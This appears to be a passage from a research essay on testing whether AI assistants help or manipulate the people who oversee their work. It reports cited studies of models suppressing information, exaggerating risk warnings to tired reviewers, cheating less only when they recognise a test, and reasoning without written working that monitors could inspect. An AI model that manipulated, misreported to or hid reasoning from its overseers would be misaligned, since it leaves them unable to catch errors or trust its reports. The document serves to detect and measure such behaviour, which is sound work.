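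The closest published work is *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026). It tested six models on 13,590 scenarios, varying the instructions about honesty, the incentive, and how much the model needed manipulation to succeed. In one task, an agent sorted 20 emails for a product manager. Its hidden instructions said that messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, would count against its performance. The researchers measured how much more often it held back important messages on that topic than other important messages. Claude Opus 4.7 treated the two almost identically. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 72 percentage points when its instructions permitted suppression and about 20 points even when they forbade it.

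Incentives that the researchers only described in the prompt had little effect on average, while incentives that changed the agent's actual score or outcome had a much larger one. A developer who adds "you will be rewarded for clicks" to a prompt and sees no change has therefore learned little about what training on clicks would do. Running the pairs on the model before and after that training is a better test. Models also differed. In the email task, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 responded about as strongly to the described incentive as to the instructions about honesty.

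Zaman and colleagues also found that a model's rank in one task barely predicted its rank in another, with an average correlation of 0.055. For example, the model that manipulated most in debates was the least manipulative in sales. An assistant that does well in tests on invoices therefore still needs to be tested on code.

### Comparing stated risks with outcomes

An assistant could pass every paired test by exaggerating equally to everyone. To detect this, developers need a calibration table, which groups cases by the risk the assistant stated and gives the share of each group that had a fault. Suppose they take 1,000 past changes, 100 of which had faults, and show each to the assistant twice.

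| Stated risk | With an alert overseer | With a tired overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 of 750 faulty (2%) | 10 of 500 faulty (2%) |
| 20% | 40 of 200 faulty (20%) | 25 of 300 faulty (8%) |
| 90% | 45 of 50 faulty (90%) | 65 of 200 faulty (33%) |

With an alert overseer, the assistant is accurate in every row. With a tired one, it states an average risk of 25% for work that is actually faulty 10% of the time. If the developers had combined the two columns, they would have found a fault in 44% of the cases rated at 90% and might have concluded that the assistant was simply overconfident. Retraining it for general accuracy might not stop it from exaggerating to tired people.

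### What existing benchmarks cover

Developers can also use published benchmarks, but most deal with people using a chatbot rather than checking its work. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts designed to provoke "dark patterns", designs that influence users against their intentions. The fourteen models tested, all now outdated, produced them in 48% of cases. "Sneaking", which means changing a text's meaning when summarising or rephrasing it, was the most common at 79%, and sycophancy was the least common at 13%.

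Sneaking is relevant to an overseer who depends on summaries. But Kran and colleagues derived their categories mainly from the incentives of a chatbot subscription business. They therefore test for false friendship and for favouring the company's own products, not for false urgency in a permission request. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how users respond to dark patterns, has similar categories, including flattery and needlessly long conversations.

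*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured whether assistants support people's ability to shape their own future, using 3,000 tests on 25 models, covering six behaviours.

| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Respecting the user's values, even odd ones | 42% |
| Correcting misinformation | 40% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39% |
| Encouraging learning | 34% |
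| Keeping social boundaries | 33% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24% |

Some of the newest models in the study scored between 62% and 81% on clarifying questions, so the low average partly reflects older models. A more important limitation for oversight is that every prompt in the clarifying-question tests left out a crucial piece of information. An assistant that asked about everything would therefore never lose points for a needless question, even though it would exhaust its overseer. Each test is also a single message, so it can't measure approval fatigue, which develops over dozens of messages.

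A few benchmarks, such as *CogManip* (2026), use longer conversations. The largest study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), randomly divided 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India into three groups. The first group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. The second talked to a model that had the same hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive. The third read cards with arguments for one side.

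In the conversations about public policy, the researchers counted eight manipulative techniques, including guilt, fear and false urgency. These appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model with instructions to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other model. But the two models changed people's views on policy about equally well, and both did better than the cards. Counting manipulative techniques therefore poorly predicts how much a model influences people. The count is still useful because it detects faults such as made-up deadlines, which are faults even if nobody believes them.

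Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative techniques in simulated conversations than in real ones, which is a reason to doubt tests that use simulated overseers. Their results also differed by country and by subject (policy, finance or health), so they may not apply to an overseer approving code.

None of these benchmarks would detect the most common failure of oversight, in which the overseer misses an error without any influence from the assistant. DarkBench wouldn't penalize an assistant for never mentioning a risk. The email task, and the tests of concealed failures by Guo and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, come closer because they compare what the agent passed on with what it knew, but they don't include a person who has to catch the error. An overseer benchmark would need work with known faults, a long series of approvals, and a record of what the overseer saw before each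 decision.

### Trials with people

A trial should randomly assign overseers to different versions of an assistant, give them realistic work that is mostly sound, and measure what share of the silent defects they catch. One group should get a plain list of changes, with no attempt to hold their attention. Akbulut and colleagues' cards provided a similar baseline. In the health task, the model without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences, which a comparison between the two models could not have revealed.

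The trial should include some defects that the assistant doesn't flag. Otherwise, a version of the assistant would score well by drawing overseers' attention to its own warnings and away from everything else.

The number of people depends on the size of the improvement. Suppose each person meets one dangerous command, and the existing version has the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's professional testers. The number needed in each group to detect a rise from p₁ to p₂ is about

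n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For a rise to 25%,

n = 7.84 × (0.1175 + 0.1875) / 0.114² ≈ 184.

| Catch rate rises from 13.6% to | People per group |
|---|---|
| 18% | About 1,070 |
| 25% | About 184 |
| 40% | About 40 |

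A trial with 20 people per group could easily miss an improvement that nearly doubled the catch rate. Giving each person several defects reduces the number of people the trial needs. With five defects each and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, it needs 184 × (1 + 4 × 0.2) / 5, or about 66 people per group. But people look harder when errors are common, so a session full of defects will overestimate the share they catch at work.

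Researchers should also count false alarms and record how long each review takes. If one version catches 5% more defects but doubles review time, a company may do better to spend the extra hours on a second reviewer.

A final session without the assistant would test what overseers can do on their own. Two versions of the assistant might produce the same catch rate while one teaches overseers where to look and the other leaves them relying on its flags. Ideally this session would come weeks later, since people can copy a method they saw an hour ago without having learned it.

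The last measure is informed endorsement. Researchers tell participants what the assistant did to hold their attention, what information about them it used and why, then ask whether they would want it to continue. They should ask before revealing how many defects each person caught, because people who did well may be more willing to excuse the assistant's methods. Objections can reveal pressure that doesn't show up in the catch rate. A false warning is still unacceptable even if participants approve of it.

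Including a version with exaggerated flags would show how much less attentive, if at all, people are when the flags are honest. Participants would have to agree beforehand that some warnings might be inaccurate, and get a full explanation afterwards. In a single session, the exaggerated version might well hold attention better, since people haven't had time to learn that its warnings are false.

### Satisfaction, confidence and time

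Developers can't find out whether oversight works by asking overseers how they felt, though that would be much easier. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of real conversations with Claude in which people's beliefs, values or actions became less well aligned with reality, and the people rated those conversations favourably. An assistant that removes every reason to stop and think is pleasant to use. Satisfaction is still worth recording, because people will switch off an honest assistant they can't stand.

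Confidence is not a reliable measure either. In the silent-defect experiment, most people who missed a defect were confident that the code was right. People also can't report a lapse on a questionnaire if they haven't noticed it. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom had only noticed they weren't checking properly when something went wrong. One said that a citation to an article that didn't exist had "snapped me out of it".

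How long overseers spend on a review and how much they interact with the assistant are easy to measure but hard to interpret. One interviewee described long exchanges with an agent that consisted mainly of "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". A review may take a long time because the overseer is being careful or because the report is badly written.

### Signs to watch for in use

Even a good trial covers a limited period and range of work, so the deployer has to keep monitoring after it ends. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people look for problems in data collected over days or weeks. Review time is more useful at the systemic level, where the deployer can compare it with the difficulty of the work.

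Suppose four in five changes are simple. In January a reviewer spends 2 minutes on each simple change and 12 on each complex one, and by June they spend 4 minutes on every change. The average is 4 minutes in both months. But complex changes now get a third of the time they used to, and a deployer who tracks only the average won't notice.

The rate at which overseers reject an assistant's work also needs to be compared with how much of that work is faulty. If a team rejected 8% of the work in January and 2% in June, the assistant may have improved, or the team may be checking less carefully. The deployer can have someone thoroughly check a random sample of all the work from June. If 2% of it is faulty, the team may be catching all the faults. If 6% is faulty, the team is catching at most a third of them.

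Overseers' requests for evidence, such as a test result or a log, should be more common when an action is hard to undo. If the requests stop, the assistant may have started including the evidence in its reports. If so, the deployer can check whether anyone opens it.

The deployer should also check whether the assistant's style changes as its overseer tires. It can take 200 reports from late in long sessions and have the same model write each one again, with the same facts but a short history of careful reviews. If the originals contain fewer caveats or put the risks lower down, the assistant is adapting to tired overseers in a way that harms them. This test is fairer than comparing early and late reports, because the work may change during the day, and it requires no new data about the overseer.

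Dissanayake and colleagues recorded first-person video, eye movements, pulse, cursor movements and keystrokes. That is reasonable in a study with 36 volunteers, but an employer who did the same would be monitoring each worker's body throughout the day. The employer would learn fairly little from this loss of privacy, because the signals are ambiguous. A long pause, for example, can mean close reading or a daydream. The product's logs usually already include timing, decisions and opened files, which the deployer can analyse for a team as a whole.

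All of these measures are subject to Goodhart's law. A reviewer can leave a complex change open while making coffee, or click "show evidence" without reading what appears. If developers reward an assistant when overseers spend longer on complex changes, the assistant may learn to describe those changes confusingly. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat their benchmark's scores as targets for a similar reason.

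Still, tests can be useful for training. OpenAI built evaluations from failures it had observed in long-running agents and found that improving a model's performance on them led to safer behaviour in real use. The evaluations resembled the work the model would do, and OpenAI checked the result outside them. A deployer could similarly use half of its past incidents for training and keep the rest for testing.

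### When models recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real work may behave well only in the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity could distinguish evaluation prompts from real ones in all six models studied, scoring above 0.7 where guessing would score 0.5. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from showing almost no sign of recognising evaluations to nearly matching American models within a few months.

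Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety evaluations and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model it was in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling it the evaluation's purpose had a large one. Stating the correct purpose and stating an incorrect one moved the results in opposite directions.

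A small experiment on a newer model seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line may have worked because it hints at the test's purpose as well as revealing that there is a test. The experiment covered a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

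Finding no difference in a paired test is therefore weak reassurance, because the assistant may have recognised the test and treated both versions honestly. Finding a difference is more informative, though Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that it might be smaller in real use. Developers can make recognition less likely by building the cases from real logs, including dull messages and half-finished work. They can also tell the assistant different purposes, some false, and see whether the risks it reports change.

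Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also try adjusting it so that the model behaves during a test as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which this worked on a model trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. Outside auditors rarely have such access, and the same paper mentions one that declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

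### Hidden reasoning and slow influence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A line such as "the reviewer is tired, so I'll call this critical" would settle most doubts about why the model raised a severity label, but developers can't count on finding one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

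According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The previous limit was about six minutes. Choosing a more alarming label takes far less thought, so a model could do it without revealing it in its written reasoning. Incriminating reasoning is still strong evidence of manipulation, but its absence is now much weaker evidence of honesty. This change affects paired tests less because they compare what the assistant tells its overseer and don't rely on its written reasoning.

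Slow influence is a problem for trials more than for scripted tests. Suppose an assistant's smooth reports reduce the share of defects its overseers catch by one percentage point a week, starting from 60%. After four weeks, they catch 56%, and a trial would need about 2,400 people per group to detect the difference from an unaffected group if each person met one defect. After 26 weeks, they catch 34%, and 54 people per group would be enough. A company with a few hundred overseers therefore does better to follow them for six months than to run an intensive one-month trial.

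It can do this without permanently withholding a new version from anyone. The company randomly chooses which teams get the version first and gives it to the others six months later. It plants errors in both groups' work on the terms the teams have agreed to. Staff will leave and the model will probably change during those six months, so the company should keep the old version running for the teams that are waiting.

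### Reading catch rate and precision together

Neither catch rate nor flag precision alone is enough to diagnose a problem. A low catch rate might mean that overseers have seen too many false flags or that they trust the assistant too much, and these problems need opposite remedies. In the table, a catch rate is high if it is well above that of a group working from a plain list of changes. Precision is low if too few flags are right to justify the time they take, as judged by the interruption rule.

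| Catch rate | Flag precision | Most likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The assistant is helping | Whether people also catch errors it didn't flag, and how they do without it |
| High | Low | Exaggeration or pressure is holding people's attention, which is manipulation if it misleads them | Whether stated risks match outcomes, and whether they rise when the overseer is tired |
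| Low | Low | Alarm fatigue | Whether responses fell as the flags accumulated |
| Low | High | Complacency | Whether people open the flags, and whether they look at anything else |

If overseers catch many errors even though the assistant's flags are poor, the assistant may be manipulating them, because people who knew the true odds would probably have stopped responding. But the overseers may instead be new, unusually conscientious, or finding the errors without the flags. And if the assistant gives a 1% risk and its flags are right one time in 100, it has misled nobody and only needs a higher threshold for flagging.

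Overseers who seem complacent may not understand the assistant's flags, even when the flags are accurate. The deployer should ask a few overseers to explain recent flags before concluding that they have stopped trying.

An assistant can also score well on both measures by unacceptable means. If all its flags are accurate but each comes with a remark about how hard it worked, its scores will look like those of a helpful assistant, so somebody still has to read a sample of the messages.

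The explanation can also change over time. Suppose an assistant exaggerates its warnings, and only 1% of them are right. In the first month its overseers believe it and catch 70% of errors, but by the sixth they have learned to distrust it and catch 20%. A deployer who measures only in the sixth month will diagnose alarm fatigue and reduce the number of warnings. The remaining warnings will be just as exaggerated, and new overseers will believe them.
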